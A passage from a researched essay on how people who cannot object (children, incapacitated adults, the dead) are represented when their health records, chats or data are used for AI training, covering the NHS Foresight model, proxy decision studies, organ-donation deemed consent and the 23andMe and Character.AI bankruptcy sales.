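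If the records are personal data, patients also have the right to object under data protection law, separately from the NHS registry. But there is no central list for these objections, and a patient would have had to know about Foresight before the training. NHS England published its account of the project only after a model existed.

The model may also have memorised parts of the histories, and medConfidential complains that nobody had assessed this risk. Luc Rocher, an Oxford privacy researcher quoted by ZME Science, says that protecting privacy in such models is an unsolved scientific problem and that they should stay under strict NHS control. The model has stayed in the secure system so far.

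### What became of the complaint

Most of what is publicly known about the ICO's conclusion comes from medConfidential, which is not neutral. Its *The Adolescent Health Study*, which criticises HDR UK at length, reports that the ICO treated NHS England, not HDR UK, as the data controller (the organisation that decides why and how data are used). The complaint had assumed otherwise, so it no longer had a basis. medConfidential also reports a finding that the project had not followed NHS England's own rules. It believes the investigation report is not public. When someone requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO withheld part of it (ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025)).

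In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about the model. According to the passages that medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and had tested predictions of Covid-related outcomes before they lost access. They had not yet asked NHS England to check and release those predictions. In the preprint, they call for transparent governance and for trials in real clinics before any regulator approves such a model.

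medConfidential draws two conclusions from the preprint. The first is that the project's publicity in 2025 had no checked results behind it, and this seems fair, since NHS England's case study says that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". The other is that HDR UK misled the ICO, because the preprint describes one of its senior researchers as coordinating approvals and access. That is a serious accusation, and the wording is weak support for it. Someone can coordinate approvals without having the power to grant them.

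The two sides still disagree about what should happen next. NHS England's case study describes Foresight as paused and says it could later use doctors' notes, blood tests and scans. It stresses that data on the whole population let the model learn about rare diseases and minority groups, which smaller datasets often miss. medConfidential wants researchers to leave out everyone who has refused, test their models inside the secure system, and release only the medical knowledge they gain there. Its proposal would protect Ruth and Maya but not Tom, Kate or Frank, because nobody has refused for them.

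medConfidential reports that in 2026 the government issued a direction allowing the GP records collected for Covid to be used for other purposes, so the next project may not need the pandemic exception. Patients who accepted the collection as an emergency measure, including those who have since died, have no chance to reconsider.

### Palantir and the opt-outs of 2026

More patients have been opting out in 2026, largely because of the Federated Data Platform, which the opt-out does not cover. The platform connects data held by different parts of the NHS, and the American company Palantir supplies it under a £330 million contract. On 21 August the health innovation minister, James Frith, told MPs that opt-outs had risen by about 60,000 in four months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, reports that he attributed the rise to media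 interest and worried that mistrust of Palantir would make patients less willing to share data.

Sixty thousand people are about 0.1 per cent of England's population. Opt-outs rose far more in 2021, when a plan to collect GP records nationally pushed the opt-out rate above 5 per cent, or roughly three million people. The launch of Palantir's platform in 2023 added only about 20,000 opt-outs.

NHS's *Make your choice about sharing data from your health records* now tells patients that the opt-out does not apply to Palantir's platform, because it processes their data for direct care. Anyone who opted out to avoid Palantir has therefore withdrawn their data from medical research but is still on Palantir's system. By the end of September, about 44,000 people had instead filed formal objections under data protection law (Stanciuc (2026), in *Palantir NHS data platform*). In November, the government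 decided to keep Palantir until March 2029. DAUK's *Palantir* (2026), a statement from a doctors' association, calls the decision a missed opportunity.

Patients also have reason to doubt what they read about access to their data. An impact assessment said that only NHS England staff could see directly identifiable records in one part of its systems, but some suppliers could see them too. NHS England apologised for the error in a reply to the National Data Guardian, an official adviser on confidentiality.

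The published figures give little information about people who depend on others. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* counts opt-outs by age, and parents or guardians must have made all of those for children under ten. It has no category for adults whose attorney or deputy decided for them. It also excludes people who have died, so it doesn't show how many of their opt-outs the NHS still honours.

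### The Health Bill

GPs could challenge Foresight partly because each practice is the data controller for its own patients' records, but this may change. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026), written in October by a GP trainee, describes a proposed shift in control over patient records from clinicians to politicians. In 2025, medConfidential reported that the health secretary wanted to make decisions about access to GP data himself. It now warns that the Health Bill, the government's proposed law for England, would let one part of the country receive data on the whole UK and use them under its local rules.

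Under national control, researchers would no longer depend on thousands of separate practices, and one authority could apply the same safeguards everywhere. But Kate and Frank cannot object, and neither has a proxy. The doctors who questioned Foresight came closest to representing them. If ministers take over the decision, they should at least have to obtain independent advice before anyone trains a model on GP records, and publish that advice.

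### Registries in Europe and California

The European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health records, will give patients a similar opt-out. From March 2029, researchers and companies can apply to use most kinds of health data for purposes that include training AI. Patients can opt out without giving reasons and change their minds later. The opt-out will not stop projects that already have a permit, and member states may override it for certain important public purposes.

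The European regulation leaves the design of the opt-out to each member state and sets no common rule on who may opt out for someone else. Parents in Belgium and Poland may therefore have to follow different procedures, and their children may take over the decision at different ages. Governments have until 2029 to settle this, and could avoid the gap in the English rules by letting a close relative refuse for an adult who has no legal representative. A mistaken refusal would do the patient little harm, and someone with formal authority could reverse it.

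California's registry covers data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use a state website called DROP to send a single deletion request that goes to every registered broker. Brokers had to begin processing these requests in August and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. They must also tell the state whether they have sold personal data to developers of generative AI. Like an objection, deletion comes too late for models that already exist, and it does not cover data that a company collected directly from the resident.

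DROP is more flexible than the NHS about who can help with a request. A resident can authorise any agent to help, such as a neighbour or a commercial privacy service, which suits an elderly man who understands the question but struggles with websites. California's general privacy law also recognises requests from parents of minors and from people with a power of attorney. If the man has dementia and never appointed anyone, his daughter would probably need a court to make her his conservator, California's version of a deputy. The law also defines a consumer as a resident of the state, which leaves little room for a request on behalf of someone who has died.

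## How well can a proxy decide for someone else?

Ruth can use her power of attorney to opt her mother, Joan, out of NHS research and planning, but she still has to decide whether she should. Doctors and relatives have long faced the same problem with patients who cannot speak for themselves, and researchers have tested how well relatives decide for them.

### Wishes first, then interests

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock set out the usual order of standards in *Deciding for Others* (1989). A proxy should first follow any instructions the person left while she was competent. If she left none, the proxy should use substituted judgement and choose what she would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, the proxy should use the best-interests standard and choose what is best for her. Ruth's cousin Kate may never have been able to form a view on medical data, so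 only the best-interests standard can guide a decision for her. A parent deciding for a baby also has only that standard to use.

Few people have left instructions about AI training, so most proxies have to rely on the other two standards, which can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose Joan was a nurse who volunteered for every study that would take her. A company now wants recordings from her memory clinic to train a model that detects dementia from speech. Joan would almost certainly have agreed. But the model will come too late to help her, and a leak would let strangers hear her at her most confused, so Ruth should refuse on a narrow view of Joan's interests. The decisions would be reversed if Joan had always hated being recorded and the training would produce a device that helped people understand her.

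English law brings the two standards closer together. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone deciding in a person's best interests must consider her past and present wishes, beliefs and values, though these are only one consideration among several.

The NHS combines both standards in *A guide to the national data opt-out for carers* (2018). It tells carers with the necessary legal power to act in the person's best interests and also to register the choice the person would want. Ruth should think about what Joan used to say about sharing information, and perhaps ask others who know her. If Joan would be happy to share, Ruth need not do anything. Ruth can send in the form if she thinks Joan would have wanted to opt out or is satisfied that opting out is best for her. These two tests could conflict in the case of Joan the nurse, and the NHS does not explain which takes priority. The most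 sensible reading follows Buchanan and Brock in putting the person's wishes first, because the NHS also advises carers who cannot work out those wishes to do what they think is best for the person.

### How often proxies are right

Because incapacitated patients cannot confirm a proxy's guess, researchers test proxies with competent people. They describe hypothetical illnesses to a person and ask which treatments she would want, while her proxy separately predicts her answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe their 2006 review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-proxy pairs and 19,526 predictions. The proxies were right about 68 per cent of the time. Proxies the patients had chosen were no more accurate than relatives the law would have appointed, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand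 did not improve accuracy.

Tossing a coin would give the right answer about half the time. A harder test is whether proxies do better than someone who knows what most people want but nothing about the patient. Shalowitz and colleagues used American survey data to write a simple rule, which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could apply the rule, it was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the proxies in 78.4 per cent, so knowing the patient gave the proxies no measurable advantage.

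Later studies have not changed this picture much. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviews research relevant to dementia and reports a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with results ranging from 33 to 100 per cent. Some of the studies it lists give more reason to think that conversation helps. In one study of 300 patient-proxy pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were almost twice as high if the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the proxy.

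Proxies also tend to be overconfident. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 older people in Switzerland with those of their partners. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but only between 35 and 81 per cent were right, depending on the question. Those who felt surer tended to do better.

### Predicting a choice about research

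Deciding whether to join a medical study is more like deciding about AI training than deciding whether to accept a ventilator is. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* covers both treatment and research decisions, using 200 pairs of patients and proxies who considered imaginary strokes. Proxies were right 96 per cent of the time about whether the patient would want a standard clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment, because almost everyone wanted it. They were right 74 per cent of the time about a conventional randomised trial, mostly because they said no for people who would have refused. They identified only nine of the 43 patients who wanted to join the trial.

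*Intensive care unit patients' opinion on enrollment in clinical research* (Pfeilsticker, Siqueri and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 208 intensive-care patients in São Paulo who could still answer for themselves, along with their representatives. The representatives were too willing, since 87 per cent would have enrolled the patient in a study but only about 74 per cent of the patients would have joined. Agreement within pairs was barely better than chance, at 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the willing patients, 93 per cent would have joined a study that only collected data from their records or about their routine care. This question is the closest in the survey to AI training, although the patients were not asked about a company's commercial model.

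None of these studies tested predictions about AI training, and proxies may well do worse there. A son may know what his father thought of feeding tubes because the family discussed them when his grandmother was dying, but he is much less likely to have heard his father's views on language models. A proxy who doesn't know the person's views may substitute his own. *Research Advance Directives* cites a study in which 62.5 per cent of proxies' judgements reflected their own wishes for the patient rather than the patient's preferences. The NHS leaflet warns carers against this, but they may not notice they are doing it.

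Proxies also have to understand what they are deciding about. Clayton and colleagues list a small experiment with 14 pairs in which every proxy who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description. AI training has no obvious equivalent to such a video, since its effects on any one person are hard to picture. Many people also never formed a wish about it.

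### Which mistakes people forgive

People may care less than researchers do about whether a proxy's choice matches the one they would have made. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, asked 503 people aged 50 and over in Michigan whether they would join four kinds of dementia study if they lost capacity. They then asked how much freedom a close relative should have to go against that wish. Depending on the kind of study, 57 to 71 per cent would give the relative at least some freedom.

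Of the respondents who wanted to take part, 74 to 81 per cent would let a relative keep them out, but only 36 to 43 per cent of those who did not want to take part would let a relative enrol them. If people feel the same way about AI training, a proxy should have wide power to refuse and much less power to consent. But the respondents were imagining a close relative and a medical study. They might give less freedom to an heir who would be paid for the data.

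Some proxies decide according to the patient's best interests instead of trying to predict what the patient would choose. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, a study of 26 experienced proxies, five rejected computer predictions of patients' wishes for this reason. Counting their decisions as wrong guesses would be unfair, though a patient who expected them to follow her wishes might still feel let down.

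### India's nominees

India lets people choose their own proxy. Section 14 of its data protection act (reproduced on Indian Kanoon) allows a person to nominate anyone to exercise her rights if she dies or becomes incapacitated. She could choose a friend who understands technology over a son who does not, and she would not need a lawyer to draw up a power of attorney.

This right is not yet available. The government issued the act's detailed rules in November 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau, but DPDP Wiki's *Section 14* lists 13 May 2027 as the start date for nomination. The Data Protection Board, which is supposed to enforce the act, still had no chair or members in mid-November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

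A nominee will also have only the rights the person had. The act lets people see, correct and erase data that a company processes with their consent, but it gives them no general right to object and does not cover data they have made public. A nominee could therefore have a dead friend's chats erased from an app, but could not use the act to keep her public posts out of a training set. Section 14 does not specify whether the nominee should follow the friend's wishes or act in her interests.

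Nomination cannot help people like Kate, who may never have been able to choose anyone. If an adult with a disability has a lawful guardian, the Indian act requires the guardian's consent. The government clarified this requirement in an order this year, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

### England's research consultees

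The Mental Capacity Act sets a different rule for research in England and Wales. If an adult lacks the capacity to consent to a study, the researcher has to look for someone who cares for her or takes an interest in her welfare, other than as a paid professional. This person, called the consultee, needs no formal legal power. A husband who cannot register an NHS opt-out for his wife because he is not her attorney could still be her consultee. If there is nobody suitable, the researcher must nominate someone with no connection to the project.

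The consultee advises on whether the person should take part and what she would probably have wanted. If the consultee says the person would have declined, the researcher must leave her out. Even if the consultee is in favour, the researcher must respect any earlier refusal and stop if the person seems to object. The law thus gives most weight to evidence of a refusal, which is probably what most of the people in Michigan would have wanted.

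The person can often take part in the decision too. *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity* describes a survey of 59 people with Alzheimer's disease and 60 relatives connected with an American drug trial. Relatives of patients who could not legally consent reported that these patients had been just as involved in the decision as patients who could.

Consultees would be well suited to a study that recorded Joan's speech to train a model. But the act requires them only for research that would legally need the participants' consent if they had capacity. A developer that trains on anonymised records, or on web pages under legitimate interests, does not need anyone's consent, so it does not have to find a consultee. People who cannot object are therefore not guaranteed a consultee in the cases where everyone else has to rely on an opt-out.

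### Organ donation

Organ donation is a large test of how families respond when the law treats silence as consent. Since May 2020, England has presumed that most adults are willing to donate their organs after death unless they have refused, a rule known as deemed consent. Doctors still ask the family and, in practice, do not go ahead without its support.

*Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of English families who agreed to donation fell from 69 per cent in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2025. The number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. The opt-out rule took effect during the pandemic, and public opinion of the NHS has since worsened. Deemed consent has not brought the increase its supporters hoped for, though a government-commissioned evaluation concluded that it probably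 did not cause the decline.

The Netherlands also changed its law in 2020 and registered "no objection" for every adult who did not reply. The share of families who agreed rose from 48 per cent in 2020 to 56 per cent in 2025, partly because doctors stopped approaching many families of people who had registered a refusal. Across all potential donors, consent stayed at around 35 per cent.

Families are far more likely to support organ donation when they know their relative had made a decision than when consent is deemed. In the year to March 2026, relatives across the UK refused in 602 of the 1,092 cases that relied on deemed consent, according to NHS Blood and Transplant (2026). When families knew that their relative had made a decision, almost 90 per cent supported donation, though families also overruled 167 people who had said they wanted to donate. Some of the 602 refusals may have matched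 what the person wanted, since the families could have known something that the register did not show. McLaughlin and Mays (2024), in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, argue that the English system tries to respect both the dead person's decision and the family's power to override it, and achieves neither.

English law also lets people appoint a representative to decide about donation for them. In January 2026, Jansen and colleagues found that only 136 people had done so, in a country of 57.7 million. Nomination may prove more popular in India, but a system for AI training that depended on it would probably leave out almost everyone.

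Deemed consent for organs has narrower limits than most opt-outs for data. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt out legislation reports* explains that it applies only to adults who could understand the rule and who normally lived in the country. It does not cover research or education, which McLaughlin and Mays note require someone's explicit consent. The NHS data opt-out, by contrast, presumes permission for research from people of any age and capacity. Taking an organ is more serious than copying a record, but that does not explain why someone who could never have understood an opt-out should count as having given permission.

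### Predicting a patient's choice with AI

If relatives often guess wrong, a language model might predict a patient's wishes more accurately. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a model on what a patient wrote before losing capacity, such as emails, blog posts and answers to medical questionnaires. Developers could add health records and purchases, and could give the medical material more influence by training on it more often. Doctors and relatives would then ask the model which treatment the patient would have wanted, how sure she would have been, and how much say she would have wanted her family to have.

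This differs from Shalowitz and colleagues' rule, which relies on what similar people want. Critics say the rule ignores the patient's own reasons, even if it gets the answer right. A model trained on the patient's writing might reflect those reasons and could cite an email in which she explained them.

Personalised prediction of patients' preferences is still largely untested. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues were still working on a version that uses a language model (*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, 2026). They report that another team's prototype, which used different methods, was up to 70.6 per cent accurate, about as accurate as a relative. They also cite simulations of 1,052 people, built from two-hour interviews, which matched those people's survey answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks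 later. This does not mean that the simulations were right 85 per cent of the time. The result is still impressive, but most people who have died or lost capacity never gave such an interview.

Using a predictor to decide about AI training would also be circular. A developer would have to train a model on a dead woman's emails to predict whether she would have allowed training on them. If the model predicted that she would have refused, the developer would already have trained on her emails.

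Earp and colleagues write about treatment decisions, but they face the same problem of permission. In 2024 they listed four options for a patient who had not agreed in advance, without choosing between them: ask a proxy, use only public information, go ahead without consent, or do without the model. They now say that patients should ideally give permission beforehand, and that otherwise a proxy could consent or the developer could use only public data. At first, they would require explicit consent, from the patient or a proxy, for each type of data. They add that a hospital could run the model on its own computers so that the patient's emails never reach an outside company.

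Advance permission solves the problem, but a person who can give it could also be asked directly about other AI training. Asking a proxy means relying on the proxy's judgement, which the model was supposed to improve. Limiting the model to public posts assumes that training on them is acceptable, which may be what is in dispute. Keeping the model inside the hospital reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't make up for the missing consent.

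The circularity is easier to accept in medicine. A family may reasonably open a private diary to find out whether a woman in a coma would want to stay on a ventilator, because somebody has to decide and a mistake could be terrible. A developer that does not know whether she would have agreed to training on her emails can leave them out.

### Would she have agreed?

Even a perfect prediction of a person's choice would not settle whether a developer may use her data. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Better predictors help only with the factual question. The moral claim depends on whether hypothetical consent, the consent a person would have given if asked, can justify anything.

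Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, thought that hypothetical consent could not replace real consent. He wrote in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not entitle anyone to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, many people would have let a researcher use their forum posts for nothing in 2009, before anyone knew how much AI companies would pay for such text.

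David Enoch defends a limited role for hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He distinguishes two things people value about autonomy, sovereignty (having the final say) and non-alienation (living in accordance with one's deepest commitments). Hypothetical consent cannot provide sovereignty, because the person has not decided anything. What someone would have agreed to can still matter for non-alienation, because it may show whether an action fits their deepest commitments.

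On Enoch's view, Ruth has a good reason to let researchers use Joan's recordings to detect dementia if Joan spent her life volunteering for medical studies. Her volunteering is little help in judging whether she would want her voice in a commercial chatbot. This approach also helps only if the person had commitments that bear on the question. A man may post about model railways for ten years without giving any sign of what he would have thought of AI training, and a prediction that he would probably have clicked "accept" is weak grounds for using his posts.

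The prediction also depends on what the imaginary question includes. Joan might have agreed if a doctor had explained the project over an afternoon, and refused if she had learned that a company would sell the model. In Michigan, people became more willing to take part in dementia research after spending a day hearing from experts and discussing it with others. They were also more willing than people who had received only written information. A developer that relies on hypothetical consent should have to state what it imagines telling Joan, including who would profit and whether she could withdraw. Someone without a stake in the answer should check it.

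If a company has a working address for a former user, it should ask her instead of predicting her answer. If it has no address, a prediction may still give it a reason to leave her data out, but not her permission to use it.

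## Who can speak for large groups of people who cannot object?

Ruth can decide for her mother, Joan, because she knows her and has only one person to think about. Such decisions are harder to arrange for millions of people, some of whom, like Kate, have no proxy. Character.AI, the chatbot service that declared bankruptcy in October 2026, had more than 2.1 million American accounts registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). To ask about each child's chats, the company would have to find the right parent, who might not know that the account exists. The parent would then face the same question from every other developer. Even an attentive parent can usually only say yes or no. She cannot inspect a training set or negotiate safeguards, and can rarely afford to sue.

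An organisation that acts for everyone at once can do these things without waiting for anyone to fill in a form, but the people it acts for did not choose it, and most will never hear of it.

### Representing people who never asked

Thomas Hobbes thought that a representative is someone whom others have authorised to act in their name. Other theorists stress accountability, such as voters' power to remove a politician. Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that both accounts leave out what a representative does between being authorised and being held to account. In her view, representing people means acting in their interest and responding to them. The people represented need not give instructions, but they must be capable of judging for themselves, so someone who looks after a baby does not represent him.

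Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) starts with the claim to speak for others, which anyone can make. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said that he represented many Africans although they had not asked him to. Saward argues that such a claim can be legitimate without an election if the people concerned accept it and are free to reject it. A missing user could accept or reject a claim if she heard about it, but a toddler or a dead man could not, so Saward's test is nearly as hard to pass as Pitkin's.

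### Consumer and privacy groups

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person ask a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf, but this does not help someone who cannot ask. The article also allows member states to let such organisations act without anyone's mandate. Germany's federation of consumer organisations brought a case against Meta, and in 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the organisation need not identify any individual victim beforehand.

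This power does not extend to opt-outs. Without a mandate, an organisation can argue that a developer broke the law, but Article 80 does not let it exercise the right to object for everyone who has kept silent. Verbraucherzentrale NRW could therefore argue that Meta had failed the balancing test, but could not object on behalf of every toddler in Germany.

Since June 2023, the EU's Representative Actions Directive has also let approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers. They can seek an order to stop a practice without any consumer's agreement. For compensation, each country decides whether people must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but people who live in another country must always opt in. Germany requires everyone to opt in. SOMI's collective action in Germany could therefore win better safeguards for every child whose data Meta used, but damages only for those whose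 parents register.

Neither organisation got the emergency injunction it wanted against Meta, and SOMI failed because it applied too late. SOMI is a foundation, which has no members under Dutch law, so even its supporters cannot vote out the board over this. Complaints to regulators seem to have achieved more. noyb filed complaints in eleven countries in June 2024, and about a week later Meta postponed its European training, eventually for almost a year. Regulators also had concerns of their own, so the delay was not due to noyb alone.

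### Two claims against Google

In England, one person can sue on behalf of everyone with "the same interest" in a claim, without asking them. Richard Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, used this rule to sue Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users. He said Google had secretly tracked them in 2011 and 2012 by getting around the privacy settings in Apple's browser. His lawyers suggested £750 for each person, or roughly £3 billion in total.

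The Supreme Court blocked *Lloyd v Google* in November 2021 because Lloyd wanted the same sum for everyone without proving what had happened to anyone. The judges did not object to him acting for people who had never heard of him. Under the law at the time, each person had to show financial loss or distress, and losing control of their data was not enough. Lloyd could have asked for a ruling that Google had broken the law and left individuals to claim damages afterwards. But the company funding his case would have earned nothing from that ruling, and people who cannot object would mostly have been unable to make the later claims.

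In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them for Streams, an app that alerted doctors to acute kidney injury using a fixed NHS formula rather than a model trained on the records. Andrew Prismall sued on behalf of all the patients, but on a different legal ground from Lloyd's, misuse of private information. English courts can award damages in such cases for the loss of control itself, which avoided Lloyd's main problem.

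Whether a patient can expect privacy depends on what her record contains and what she has already made public. To make the same claim for 1.6 million people, Prismall had to leave out everything that made some of their claims strong. He was left arguing the case of a patient who had perhaps visited the hospital once about something minor and told her friends online. The High Court found that such a patient had no realistic prospect of winning, and the Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. A claim limited to patients with HIV, for example, might have stood a better chance, but it would have offered a funder less money and left out everyone else.

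The Information Commissioner found in 2017 that the Royal Free had broken data protection law, so the patients' difficulty was getting a remedy. Article 80 allows governments to let organisations sue over data without a mandate from the people affected, but the British government decided against this in 2021.

### An ombudsman for 23andMe's customers

American bankruptcy law provides for someone to look after customers who do not come to court. If a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in a way that its privacy policy may not allow, the judge can order the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman investigates and advises the judge.

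The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. The privacy ombudsman in the case, law professor Neil Richards, met the company, two bidders, regulators and customers' lawyers, and wrote a 211-page report, according to WashU's *Richards serves as privacy ombudsman in 23andMe bankruptcy case* (2025). He also drew on messages from worried customers, as The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data* explains. This is the kind of responsiveness Pitkin had in mind, but Richards could hear only from customers who were alive and following the case.

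Richards nevertheless made proposals for the others, which the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri describes in *In re 23andMe Holding Co*. He wanted the company to get each customer's express consent before the sale. Failing that, the buyer could hold the data but not use them until the customer agreed, so a missing woman's DNA would have stayed out of research if she never replied. He also suggested letting a dead customer's next of kin delete the data, and deleting accounts whose owners had not logged in for years or answered emails. Permission for research would end at death unless the customer had chosen to donate the data to science.

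In June 2025 Judge Brian Walsh approved the $305 million sale of 23andMe to TTAM, a non-profit run by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. He refused to require customers' consent. He reasoned that customers would be dealing with the same business under the same privacy policy, and that the buyer might withdraw if it had to ask them all. The company could also have reached the same result through a reorganisation that needed nobody's consent.

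Texas argued that its law gave customers control over their genetic data. Walsh replied that a customer "does not exercise control by doing nothing" and could always delete her account. About 1.9 million people had done so since the bankruptcy began. His answer is reasonable for customers who can log in, but not for those who have died. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, pointed out that California's genetic privacy law forbids companies to infer express consent from inaction. Walsh found that the sale did not break California's law either.

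More than 30 states initially objected to the sale, and five still opposed it at the end. When Texas complained that people had not had enough notice, Walsh said that the attorneys general had "ably represented the interests of their citizens". Having a representative can thus make a sale easier to approve, even if the representative loses.

TTAM did agree to keep customers' deletion rights, set up a privacy board and not share personal data with insurers. A different buyer might have offered less. In *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* (Ram, Prince and colleagues, 2025), legal scholars warn that such sales will happen again and that existing laws do not fully protect the data. Companies may also avoid an ombudsman by removing names before a sale, since the rule covers only personally identifiable information. De-identified data still attracts buyers, and Google won an auction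 for the bankrupt Spirit Airlines' data in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026).

### The sale of Character.AI

Voters elect most state attorneys general, and the legal doctrine of *parens patriae* lets a state protect residents who cannot protect themselves. In November 2026, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked a Delaware bankruptcy court to reject Character.AI's plan to sell its platform, including the chats from more than 21 million American accounts.

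Some Character.AI users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The company said in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. The US Trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous", according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

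Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it, made the opening bid of $10 million. The proposed contract did not restrict what the buyer could do with the data (Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The buyer would not have had to honour deletion requests, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*. The states wanted the judge to exclude at least children's chats and other sensitive data. They also asked him to exclude models trained on such data, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

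Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the states had already persuaded the court to order the appointment of an ombudsman. The US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. She must report to the court before any sale goes through, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

On 2 December, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs the auction winner, with a bid now worth over $32 million. Of this, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company promises in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or any associated data. The court had not approved the sale as of 5 December. It will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to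 complete the deal around the end of the month.

If the court approves these terms, the states will have won much of what they asked for on behalf of children. But the terms would probably not help a 15-year-old who registered as an adult, and perhaps not a 19-year-old who used the service at 16. The states wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, whereas the announcement refers to "under-18 users". It does not mention what will happen to the children's data that the buyer does not get. Adults' chats, presumably including those of adults who have died, will move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts.

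The buyer will also get the AI models, which Character.AI trains on users' interactions, according to its own documentation. Jones raises the case of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. His mother sued the company and settled in October. It is still unclear whether the company trained its models on his chats. If it did, leaving his account out of the sale would not remove what the models learned from them.

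### Communities and their dead

Some Indigenous communities claim authority over data about their members and ancestors, whether or not each member has agreed. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). The principles, which have no legal force of their own, respond to the open-data movement, which focuses mainly on making data easy to find and reuse.

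Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia avoid the names, pictures and voices of people who have recently died. When the Yolŋu actor David Gulpilil died in 2021, the media called him David Dalaithngu for three days in keeping with this custom. Other families keep the restrictions for months or years. The custom applies even if the dead person appointed no one to speak for them. Someone who followed it after earlier deaths probably expected others to follow it after their own, which is better evidence of their wishes than most proxies have.

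AI training is hard to reconcile with a mourning restriction that a family can lift when it is ready. A developer who trains a model on a photograph during the mourning period cannot easily remove the face afterwards. Australian broadcasters often show a warning so that viewers can turn away, but an image generator could produce a likeness without one. Developers could respect the custom by leaving such pictures out until the family agrees, if they knew whom to ask.

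Communities have had more success with data they hold themselves. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster owned by five Māori tribes in New Zealand, has decades of recordings of elders. In 2018 it persuaded some 2,500 people to record more than 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days, and used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system. It does not sell the recordings, and its licence requires that any use benefit Māori. Even so, OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio from the web.

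Community authority can also override an individual. A woman who left her community at 18 may have wanted her photographs to be freely available, or may have rejected its leaders altogether. The CARE principles do not settle who decides in such a dispute.

### Data trusts and citizens' juries

In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence propose that people pool their data rights and let trustees exercise them. The trustees would have a legal duty of loyalty to the members, who could choose between trusts with different aims. Because it would hold many people's rights, a trust could bargain with a developer in a way that one parent cannot. Members could also instruct a trust to keep refusing AI training on their data after they die, but it could enforce the refusal only if a law or contract still bound the developer.

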